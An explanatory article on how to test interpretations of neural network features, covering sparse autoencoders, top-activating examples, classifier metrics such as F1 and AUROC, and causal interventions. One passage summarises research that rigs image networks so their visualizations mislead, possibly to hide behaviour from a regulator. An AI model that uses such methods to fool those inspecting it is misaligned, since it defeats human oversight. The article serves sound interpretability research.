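# Evaluating Neural Network Feature Interpretations with Quantitative Metrics and Causal Interventions

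## What an interpretation of a feature claims

A feature interpretation is a statement that gives a human meaning to some part of a neural network, such as that a certain neuron responds to pets or that a certain pattern of activity stands for French text. Such statements come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by examining their internal workings. A network's behaviour isn't written by hand but comes from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs improve. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers can state exactly what arithmetic each neuron performs without knowing why it produces the behaviour they see. With a correct interpretation, they could monitor a model for a given concept or change what it does by changing one number. If the interpretation is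 wrong, the monitor can miss cases and the change can have no effect.

### Neurons, directions and SAE features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token, and these lists are the internal activity that researchers study. A neuron is a single entry in such a list, and its activation on a token is the number at that entry. (In language models the word usually refers to entries inside the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time.)

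A direction is a set of weights, one for each entry. The direction's activation is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by its weight. If the activity on a token is (2, 0, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the activation is 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2. A neuron is a direction with weight 1 on one entry and 0 on all the others.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the activity x on a token as

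x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ is its decoder direction, the fixed vector that the feature adds when it fires. The SAE's encoder computes each fᵢ(x) by taking a weighted sum of the activity, adding a constant and replacing any negative result with zero. Training reduces both the error in the rebuilt activity and the total size of the activations. Keeping that total small leaves most features at zero on any given token. Each SAE feature therefore has encoder weights that determine when it fires and a decoder direction that determines what it adds.

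The word "feature" can refer to a neuron, a direction or an SAE feature, each of which yields one number per token, called its activation. A feature fires when its activation exceeds a threshold, often zero. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses a feature's highest activation on any token as its activation for the whole sentence, since a feature may respond strongly to one word and not at all to the rest.

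Many researchers moved from neurons to SAE features because many neurons don't fit a single description. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page). A well-known neuron in an image model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

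The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if their directions overlap and few concepts occur at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a small case with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each representing a concept. When only one concept is present, with strength t, its own direction gives a reading of t and the other two give −t/2. Setting negative readings to zero recovers all three values exactly, from only two neurons. But when all three concepts are present at equal strength, the directions cancel, and the activity is the same as if none were present.

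SAEs are meant to undo this overlap. In the run they examined most closely, Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Anthropic reports that a blinded human rater scored the features much higher for interpretability than the neurons. However, Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the classic evidence for tangled neurons.

### Input, output and reliance

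Saying that a feature "represents" a concept doesn't specify what would make that interpretation true. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance and, when active, promotes the concept of war. Someone would label it "business competition" from the inputs alone or "war" from the outputs alone, and would need both to see that it promotes talk of trade wars and bidding wars.

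An interpretation's input claim describes which inputs make the feature fire. Bricken and colleagues divide this claim into specificity, meaning that the concept is usually present when the feature fires, and sensitivity, meaning that the feature usually fires when the concept is present. The output claim describes how the feature's firing changes the model's output.

The two claims can name different concepts because an SAE's encoder weights and decoder direction are separate sets of numbers. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) examined both sets in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer, they counted the features that line up with a coherent cluster of tokens, such as spelling variants of one word. For the encoder weights, the share of such features was very high in the earliest layers and negligible after the first third of the network. For the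 decoder directions, it started near zero and rose above 50% at the last layer. An early feature in that model may therefore have a clear trigger but no effect that a word could name. The encoder and decoder profiles were similar in two Gemma-2 models, which use the same token vectors for input and output, so the size of the gap depends partly on the model's design.

A stronger claim is that the model relies on the feature for a given behaviour, meaning that the behaviour would change if the feature were absent. This goes beyond the output claim, because a feature can push toward a result that the model would reach anyway by other routes. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Use and usability*, which reviews what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation". An internal state may carry information relevant to a system's goals,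 in a format that later stages could easily use, and still play no part in what the system does. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) includes actual use in its definition, under which a part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if removing or manipulating that part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

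Suppose a researcher describes a feature as "medical advice". The input claim is that the feature fires on passages that give medical advice and rarely on others. The output claim is that its firing makes the model's text more like medical advice. The reliance claim is that the model depends on the feature when advising people who ask about their health. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

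The feature might fire on exactly the right passages while later layers make almost no use of what it adds. Only the input claim would then be true, because forcing the feature on would produce no medical advice and switching it off would not change any answer about health.

Or it might fire only on the word "discharge" in battery manuals, with a decoder direction that makes sentences about symptoms and doses more likely. In a battery manual, its effect is too weak to change the next word. Forcing the feature to a high value fills the output with medical advice, so the output claim is true. But the feature never fires on health questions, so the model cannot be relying on it there.

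The claim about reliance can be true when the claims about inputs and effect are false. For example, a feature might fire whenever someone describes a problem and asks what to do, whether the problem is a rash, a leaking boiler or a letter from the tax office, and its effect might be to turn explanation into instructions. With the feature switched off, the model explains what rashes are but recommends nothing, so it relies on the feature to give medical advice. Yet "medical advice" misdescribes both the feature's inputs and its effect, because most of its firings have nothing to do with medicine and amplifying it produces instructions on any subject.

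### Three kinds of evidence

The oldest and easiest check is to read the passages that activate the feature most. A researcher runs the model over a large collection of text, sorts the passages by the feature's activation, and looks for what the top ones share. A language model now often does the reading and writes the description. This check gives evidence about only part of the input claim, because the top passages show only what activates the feature most strongly. It leaves out weaker activations, which may have other causes, and passages of medical advice that don't activate the feature at all.

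Classifier metrics address those gaps. The researcher takes texts that people or a language model have labelled for the presence of the concept and measures how well the feature detects it. Precision is the fraction of the feature's activations that are correct, and recall is the fraction of the concept's instances that the feature detects. F1 and AUROC each summarize performance in a single number. These metrics test only the input claim, so a feature with a perfect score could still have no effect on the model's output.

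Interventions change the feature while the model runs and compare the result with an unaltered run. Ablation replaces the feature's activation with zero, its average or its value on another input. Activation patching copies internal activity from the run on one input into the run on another. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activity. Steering mainly tests the output claim, since it shows what a strong push does, possibly in contexts where the feature would never fire. Ablation and patching can test reliance, because they show whether something the model already does survives the change. This division is not strict. *From Input to Output* (2026) tests output effects by intervening only in contexts where the feature already fires, on the grounds that a description should cover what the active feature does there.

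### Why association does not establish cause

Open umbrellas predict wet streets, but closing them would not dry the streets, because rain causes both. A feature can likewise predict a model's behavior without causing it. Suppose an early layer detects that a user has described symptoms, and this detection both activates the "medical advice" feature and, by a separate route, leads the model to give medical advice. The feature will then predict the advice almost perfectly while contributing nothing to it. More examples will not reveal this, because the shared cause will keep producing both. Setting the feature by hand separates it from its usual cause. If the advice stays the same, the feature was not producing it, at least not on its own.

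*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal, a model's declining of harmful requests, to show what different kinds of evidence support. If activity at some layer predicts refusal, a researcher may conclude that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may conclude that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). On the paper's account, even a description that correctly predicts a feature's activations on new text is evidence only of association.

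SAE features also need this check because, as Bricken and colleagues point out, an SAE learns from activations alone, so its features could in theory reflect patterns in the training text that have no bearing on how the network functions. To test this, they set a feature that fires on Arabic script to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. They also held the feature at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, to see whether the output would change as the description implied. The SAE was not trained on these downstream effects, so they were an independent check on the features it learned.

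Causal evidence is also incomplete. If steering a feature produces medical advice, a researcher still cannot infer which inputs activate the feature, as the battery-manual case shows.

### Why discovery and test data must differ

A description of a feature written to fit twenty passages will fit those passages, so it has to be tested on other data to find out whether it fits more than those twenty.

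*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly a test can go wrong when it relies on the examples that activate a neuron most. The paper audits descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. Each description's original score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but be described as "year 2000 and 2001". The five top passages contain "2000" and agree with the description, so the test catches the error only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%. The description will therefore nearly always get a perfect score, even though the neuron doesn't fire on one of the two years the description names. Huang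 and colleagues instead start from the description, generate sentences containing the things it names, and check whether the neuron fires on them.

Searching for a feature creates the same problem as describing one. Imagine ten texts, five with medical advice and five without, and 16,384 features that each fire at random on half of all texts. Each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so about sixteen will. A researcher who picks the best match will have a feature that appears to detect medical advice perfectly but is unrelated to it. On ten new texts, it will be right about half the time. Real features do not fire at random, but the risk of chance matches still grows with the number of candidates. Joshi and colleagues note that this risk is familiar wherever researchers test many hypotheses on high-dimensional data.

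The data that suggested an interpretation cannot also confirm it. The same applies to interventions. If a researcher tries several features and steering strengths on a set of prompts and keeps the combination that works best, the success rate on those prompts is too high, and a fair estimate needs new prompts. An interpretation should at least be tested on new passages from the same source, but these will repeat any coincidences in that source. If all its medical advice comes from one website, a feature that detects the website's house style will pass a test for detecting medical advice. Bricken and colleagues therefore ask that an interpretation make sense across a diverse dataset, which may include artificial or unusual examples made to test it.

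## Reading the examples that activate a feature most

To interpret a feature, researchers sort passages from a large body of text by how strongly they activate it, then name what the top ten or twenty have in common. For image models, they sort images instead.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 10 million tokens of web text through Google's language model Gemma 2 9B and collected excerpts of 32 tokens, marking the tokens on which the feature fired. Without the marks, a reader might think a feature responds to cooking when it fired only on a comma in a passage about cooking. In a model that reads from left to right, text after a marked token can't have made the feature fire there, so the reader only needs to look at that token and the text before it.

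Excerpts can be too short to activate the feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found that when they cut the examples to ten tokens on either side, many features no longer fired on their own. The corpus can also lack the concept. In a large SAE that Paulo and colleagues studied, about 15% of the features never fired on the web sample, but only 1% never fired on a corpus closer to the SAE's training data.

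The main advantage of this method is that nobody has to guess the concept beforehand. A test against labelled data can only check concepts that somebody thought to label, and few people would have labelled a corpus for web addresses with query parameters (the part after the question mark that tells a site what to fetch). A language model gave one feature in Gemma that description after reading only the feature's examples. Using the description, a language model could tell correctly marked excerpts from wrongly marked ones 97% of the time.

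Reading examples is also cheap. Paulo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, forty excerpts per feature and put the cost of describing a million features at $200. On the hundred features that people also described, the human descriptions scored about the same as the model's.

### One neuron, three convincing meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried the procedure on BERT, an older language model from Google. BERT's final layer represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron.

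The examples that activated neuron 221 most followed a different pattern in each of three corpora. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top ones were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones opened with a date and described an event, such as Everton's talks about a new stadium or an RAF pilot's decision to ram a German bomber. In a sample of online novels, the top sentences described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Anyone who had used only one of these corpora would have found a clear interpretation and had no reason to doubt it.

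To find out how common this was, the researchers added a second Wikipedia sample and showed annotators ten sentences at a time. Some sets contained the top ten sentences for a neuron. Others contained the top ten for a random direction, which gives each of the 768 entries a random weight. The rest contained ten sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from but not how the researchers had chosen them. Two annotators judged each set.

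| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns for random directions were also as strong as those for neurons. Where annotators found a pattern, it covered an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences for random directions and 6.8 for neurons. The patterns changed with the corpus, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

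Shi and colleagues note that the paper gives no confidence intervals. The samples are small, and by a standard calculation the true rate could be anywhere from 61% to 91% for neurons and from 66% to 91% for random directions, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between them. The rate for random sentences, between 6% and 31%, is clearly lower than both.

These figures show that finding a pattern is very weak evidence of meaning, not that BERT's neurons are meaningless. Suppose that every meaningful direction yields a pattern and that 82% of meaningless ones do too. If someone initially gave a neuron a 50% chance of being meaningful, finding a pattern should raise that to only 55%.

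Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the patterns first to the corpora, not to the direction. Each sentence is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and each corpus forms a cloud of points separate enough that a simple classifier can tell the corpora apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction are therefore in a different part of the space for each corpus.

That explains why the patterns differ but not why they exist. The researchers suggest that they arise because BERT tends to place similar sentences close together. If the top ten sentences come from one small neighbourhood at the edge of a cloud, they will share that neighbourhood's theme, whatever direction led there. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among the top ten with the distances from each sentence to its nearest neighbours. The two sets overlapped more for directions with a pattern than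 for those without (0.026 against 0.010). Both figures are small on a scale that runs to 1, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't show that it accounts for most of the effect.

One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets, which suggests that some patterns also depended partly on who was reading.

BERT does have directions whose meaning holds across corpora. The researchers sorted the sentences in each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often particular words appeared in each group. For about 1.6% of the neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common, or steadily less common, in all four corpora as activation rose, which would almost never happen by chance. But these trends span the whole range of activation, so someone who reads only the ten sentences with the highest activation is very unlikely to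 notice them.

A more varied corpus is the obvious remedy. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its interpretations are safer because its text came from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. The paper concedes the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text. A varied corpus also doesn't solve the problem of neighbourhoods, since a random direction will still lead to one.

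Researchers need a random baseline to test whether features are easier to interpret than arbitrary directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) includes one and uses a language model to write and test the descriptions. Individual entries in the activations passed between layers were no easier to interpret than random directions, much as in BERT, but sparse autoencoder (SAE) features scored higher than the baselines. This is good evidence that SAE features differ from arbitrary directions.

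A clear pattern in a feature's top examples is limited evidence that the feature reflects something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models whose weights were still random, and in many settings the features got automated interpretability scores similar to those from trained models (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). An SAE can apparently find describable patterns in text that has only passed through a random network.

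### What top images help people predict

The BERT annotators only had to notice a pattern. If the pattern describes the neuron, people who have seen it should also be able to predict how the neuron will respond to new inputs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with Inception V1, an image classifier. A unit here is a group of neurons that detect the same thing in different parts of the image. Units in the early layers respond to features such as stripes, and those in later layers respond to features such as parts of objects.

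In each trial of the main experiment, participants saw reference images that activated a unit very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The references were either photographs or synthetic images called feature visualizations, which a program makes by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Many researchers had expected synthetic images to be more informative, because a photograph of a dog's eye nearly always shows the rest of the dog too.

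Participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images. With no references, they did little better than chance. Experts did no better than lay people. Results changed little whether the researchers picked the units at random or chose ones that looked easy to interpret, which eases the concern that published examples make the method look better than it is. With only one strongly activating photograph as reference, accuracy fell to 73%.

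Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that the 92% figure is close to a best case. One of the two new photographs came from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom. A participant could therefore do well by recognising another top example, without knowing how the unit responds to the thousands of images in between.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Recognising the general kind of picture was no longer enough, because they needed to know what in the photograph the unit was responding to.

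Reference images helped much less here. Participants scored 60% without any and 66% to 68% with them, whether the references were photographs, synthetic images or a mixture. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible, a rule that needs no references, scored 63%. The participants seem to have been trying, since two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only one to six percentage points higher.

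The task also has limits, because a square of fixed size removes details crudely and some pairs of copies differed little in activation. Accuracy tended to rise when the difference was larger. Still, the two experiments are consistent. Top photographs help people recognise the sort of image that activates a unit, but do little to show which part of the image is responsible. Someone who sees nine dogs can't easily tell whether the unit responds to eyes, fur or whole faces, so they will probably write "dogs".

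In later experiments of the same kind, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that individual units were no easier to understand in larger models, in models trained on larger datasets, or in models with newer designs or training methods.

### Networks built to show misleading images

Nobody had manipulated the examples in these experiments. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualizations show almost anything. The researchers replaced a unit in Inception V1 that responds to feathers with six units wired together, including the original feather unit, a doughnut unit and a small classifier that tells photographs from synthetic images. The classifier can do this easily because synthetic images start out as noise and never look much like photographs. It blocks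 the doughnut signal and lets the feather signal through when the input is a photograph, and does the opposite when the input is synthetic. The new unit therefore responds to photographs of feathers as the old one did, but its visualization shows a doughnut.

The researchers did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another image classification network, they used a different method, which needs no classifier, to give all 512 units in one layer nearly identical visualizations without changing the network's accuracy. A company could in principle use such methods to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator, though the researchers doubt that this would often be realistic.

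Ordinary networks might have a similar problem, which would matter more in practice. Geirhos and colleagues examined units in the last layer of an unaltered Inception V1, where each unit stands for a known class such as "cat". If a synthetic image of a cat shows how the network recognizes cats, it should produce much the same activity throughout the network as pictures of real cats do. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, its activity was only about as similar to that of real cats as the activity from pictures of unrelated things was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

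The doughnut trick would not fool someone who looks at the photographs that activate the unit most, because the altered unit still responds to photographs of feathers. But Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* that an adversary can also alter a model to change the interpretation people draw from its most activating inputs.

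Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that doesn't depend on anyone cheating. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and a researcher who knows exactly which inputs produce those two values wants to predict the activation on other inputs. Guessing 0.5 every time guarantees an error of at most 0.5. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no prediction method based only on those two extremes can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any unit, there is another with the same extremes whose activations on other inputs are so different that the prediction must be badly wrong for at least one of the two units. Knowing the extremes doesn't even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new input's activation will be closer to 0 or 1.

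Stronger assumptions help only when they are very restrictive. If the researcher knows that the activation is a linear function of a single number, the two extremes determine the whole function, but they are not enough if it is a linear function of two or more numbers.

This result concerns what can be guaranteed in the worst case, and real units may be much better behaved. Borowski's participants predicted the extremes well from a handful of photographs. But a researcher cannot tell from the top examples alone whether a particular unit is well behaved. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network and advise against using them to confirm an interpretation. The same advice seems right for top examples from a corpus.

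### Top examples or the whole range

The examples that activate a feature most are a poor guide to its weaker activations, so a description could be based on the whole range instead. Whether this is better depends on what the weaker activations contain, which varies a good deal from feature to feature.

A feature's weaker firings sometimes extend the concept suggested by its strongest ones. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that fires most strongly on nuclear weapons and more weakly on international conflict in general. In other cases, weaker firings reveal a second concept. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) describe a neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Weaker firings can also be partly noise. Another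 feature in the 2026 paper fires most strongly on the Space Shuttle, but its weaker firings mix spacecraft with unrelated text.

Paulo and colleagues compared the two approaches by showing the language model either the forty strongest examples for each feature or a sample from the feature's whole activation range, then testing the resulting descriptions. In their detection test, a second model uses the description to predict which passages activate the feature. Half the test passages activated the feature, in equal numbers from each tenth of its range, and half did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

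One feature fires on words such as "buffer". The model described it from the top examples as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When the model used the wider sample, it added zones and cushions, as well as "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. The wider description scored 0.93 on detection and the narrower one 0.74. The top examples made the feature seem to respond to a single concept, but it also fired on words that merely look similar.

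For another feature the result was the reverse. From the top examples, the model wrote a description about food, often leftovers, and about eating, serving or storing it, which scored 0.89. From the wider sample, it wrote a vague description of words near prepositions and articles that signal possession or quantity, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

Across more than 500 features, the wider sample had a small advantage. The median detection score was 0.74 for descriptions written from all parts of the activation range and 0.72 for those written from the top. On fuzzing, a similar test of whether the right tokens are marked, the medians were 0.77 and 0.73. A third test, based on the numerical similarity of texts, slightly favoured the top examples. All these gaps are small compared with the differences between features, so the sample a description came from is a poor guide to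 its quality.

The two kinds of description tend to fail differently. Those written from top examples were better at ruling out passages that don't activate the feature, but they missed more of the passages that activate it weakly. A test that used only strong activations would not have revealed this, and researchers have often written descriptions from top examples and then tested them on similar examples. In a crowdsourced study of image models, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) also found that methods that use only highly activating inputs produce overly specific descriptions that don't fit the lower activations.

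Since neither sample reliably gives the better description, it makes sense to write one from each and compare them on new examples from the whole range of activations. At the prices above, this would cost little more.

### What the top examples leave out

A description that misses a neuron's weaker activations can leave out most of the neuron's effect on the model. Oikarinen and Weng measured this in ResNet-50 by setting each neuron to zero on 50,000 images, one neuron at a time, and recording how much the network's predictions changed. On average, the fifteen images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect, and the top hundred for 1.5%. The top half of all the images accounted for about three quarters.

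Each of the top fifteen images had more than eight times the average effect, so strong firings do matter most per image, as some researchers argue. But there are so many weaker firings that together they account for most of the total effect. The measurements come from one image classifier, whose neurons are active on most inputs. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all inputs, so its effect may well be more concentrated in its strong firings.

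Reading more examples that activate a feature, strongly or weakly, can't reveal the cases where the feature should have fired but didn't. Tian and colleagues looked for such cases by having a language model write new texts similar to a feature's examples and checking whether the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 SAE features that had scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

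People compared the new texts on which a feature had failed to fire with its real examples and judged 79% of them indistinguishable, nearly the same as for further real examples (83%), so flaws in the new texts do not explain the failures. Most of the features that seemed interpretable did respond to similar texts, but about one in sixteen had a serious gap that its examples did not reveal. The true share could be higher, because the researchers left out features that were rare or needed long passages to fire.

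Some of these gaps are oddly specific. Shi and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on words beginning with S but not on "short", because another feature, devoted to that word, fires instead. The first feature's top examples would all be words beginning with S, so "words beginning with S" would look like a perfect interpretation.

Top examples also don't show what a feature does after it fires, which for some features is easier to describe than what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. It fires where such a word is likely to come next, and these places have little else in common. The description written from its inputs scored only 0.6 on detection. Someone reading its examples would look for a shared theme in the text before each marked token, but the simplest description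 of the feature is about the words that follow.

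## Treating a feature as a classifier with precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Researchers score a feature as a classifier by counting each firing as a prediction that the concept is present and comparing these predictions with labels. The comparison includes texts on which the feature is inactive.

Researchers first treated features as classifiers in image models. *Network Dissection* (2017) used Broden, a collection of images labelled for colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit, it marked the image locations where the activation was in the unit's top 0.5% and measured how much they overlapped with the labelled regions. In language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used sparse probing, which looks for a small set of neurons that together detect a concept, and scored the results with F1 on labelled tokens.

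### From activations to predictions

A label usually applies to a whole passage, so the researcher must first pool the feature's token activations into one number per passage. Suppose a feature has an activation of 6 on "ibuprofen" and 0 on the other nine tokens of a sentence. Its maximum activation is 6, its mean is 0.6, and its last-token activation is 0 unless the sentence ends with "ibuprofen".

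The choice of pooling rule can change the result a great deal. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025, *The SuperActivator Mechanism*) compared pooling rules for directions they had fitted to labelled examples in a Llama model that handles text and images. On a text dataset labelled for emotions, F1 was 0.21 with the last token, 0.28 with the mean and 0.45 with the maximum. On photographs from a standard collection, F1 was 0.36, 0.67 and 0.83, in the same order.

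The maximum did best because most tokens within a labelled region don't have unusually high activations. In one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the activations inside labelled regions exceeded the 98th percentile of activations on images without the concept. But most images that contained the concept had at least one activation above that level. The maximum picks out this high activation, which the mean would dilute by averaging it with lower ones.

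*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) found smaller differences among 19 pooling rules. The best rule had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. On concepts of moderate difficulty, the gap between those two rules was 0.04 to 0.11. Agarwal pooled the model's whole activity and then trained a classifier on the result, so the classifier could adapt to each rule, which a fixed feature can't do.

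Max pooling produces more false positives on long passages because the feature has more chances to misfire. If a feature misfires independently on one token in a thousand, it will misfire on about 1% of ten-token sentences and 39% of 500-token passages. Scores from datasets with very different passage lengths are therefore hard to compare. It is also not always clear which pooling method a paper used. For example, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, describes max pooling in one section and mean pooling in another.

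A threshold then turns the pooled number into a yes or a no. Zero is the obvious threshold for an SAE feature, but neurons and arbitrary directions have no natural cut-off. *Network Dissection* set the threshold so that a fixed share of locations counted as firing. Goldberg and colleagues chose, for each concept, the threshold with the highest F1 on one set of examples and reported F1 on another. For most of their directions, only 5% to 10% of the activations on labelled tokens exceeded the best threshold. The choice of threshold mattered little for SAE features, probably because training already keeps these features at zero on most tokens.

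A threshold chosen this way needs testing on new data, just as a description does. *MAxBench* (2026) tries nine thresholds on every feature in an SAE and keeps the best result for each feature. This is a reasonable way to find candidate features, but not to score them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) acknowledges that it broke this rule slightly by choosing some of its settings using AUROC on test data.

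### The scores and their formulas

With the threshold in place, every passage falls into one of four groups.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Feature doesn't fire | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Four common scores use only these counts:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

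intersection over union (IoU) = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. IoU is the fraction of passages where the feature fires and the concept is present, out of all passages where at least one of these is true. Since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), the two always rank features in the same order. Neither metric counts true negatives, so adding passages that lack the concept and don't activate the feature leaves both unchanged.

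*Network Dissection* counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04, according to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022). That is equivalent to an F1 of only about 0.08, but the fixed activation threshold makes high values impossible for common concepts. A unit that fires on 0.5% of locations can't have an IoU above 0.10 with a concept that covers 5% of them, even if every firing is correct.

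AUROC needs no threshold. It takes every possible pair of one passage with the concept and one without, and gives the share of pairs in which the passage with the concept has the higher activation. Ties count half:

AUROC = (1 / n₊n₋) Σᵢ Σⱼ ([aᵢ > aⱼ] + ½[aᵢ = aⱼ])

Here i runs over the n₊ passages with the concept, j runs over the n₋ passages without it, a is the activation, and each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. The same number is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), as the threshold falls. If the data record only whether the feature fired, the formula reduces to

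AUROC = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, also covers all thresholds. The researcher lowers the threshold one step at a time, multiplies the precision P at each step by the gain in recall R, and adds up the results:

AUPRC = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ

For example, a feature might have activations of 9, 7, 4, 2 and 0 on five passages, of which only those at 7 and 2 contain the concept. Pairing each passage that contains the concept with each that doesn't gives six pairs. Three are in the right order (7 above 4, 7 above 0, and 2 above 0), so AUROC is 0.5. For AUPRC, recall rises by 1/2 when the threshold reaches 7, where precision is 1/2, and by another 1/2 when it reaches 2, where precision is 2/4. Multiplying each rise in recall by the precision at that threshold and adding the results gives an AUPRC of 0.5.

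Correlation compares the activations with the labels y, which are 1 or 0:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The bars mark averages. Correlation uses the size of each activation, whereas AUROC uses only their order. If the activations, like the labels, are all 1 or 0, the correlation equals the Matthews correlation coefficient, which *MAxBench* uses to select features.

### How rare concepts change the scores

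Suppose 500 of 100,000 passages give medical advice. A feature described as "medical advice" fires on 400 of those 500 and on 1,600 other passages. Its recall is 400/500, or 0.80, but its precision is 400/2,000, or 0.20, and its F1 is 800/2,500, or 0.32. It fires on only 1.6% of the 99,500 passages without medical advice, so its AUROC is (0.80 + 0.984)/2, or 0.89.

Suppose the researcher keeps the 500 passages with medical advice and only 500 of the others, chosen at random. At the same error rates, the feature still fires on 400 of the passages with medical advice but on only about eight of the others. F1 rises to 800/908, or 0.88, although the feature is the same.

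| Score | 500 of 100,000 passages have the concept | 500 of 1,000 passages have the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| IoU | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| AUPRC | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Correlation | 0.39 | 0.80 |

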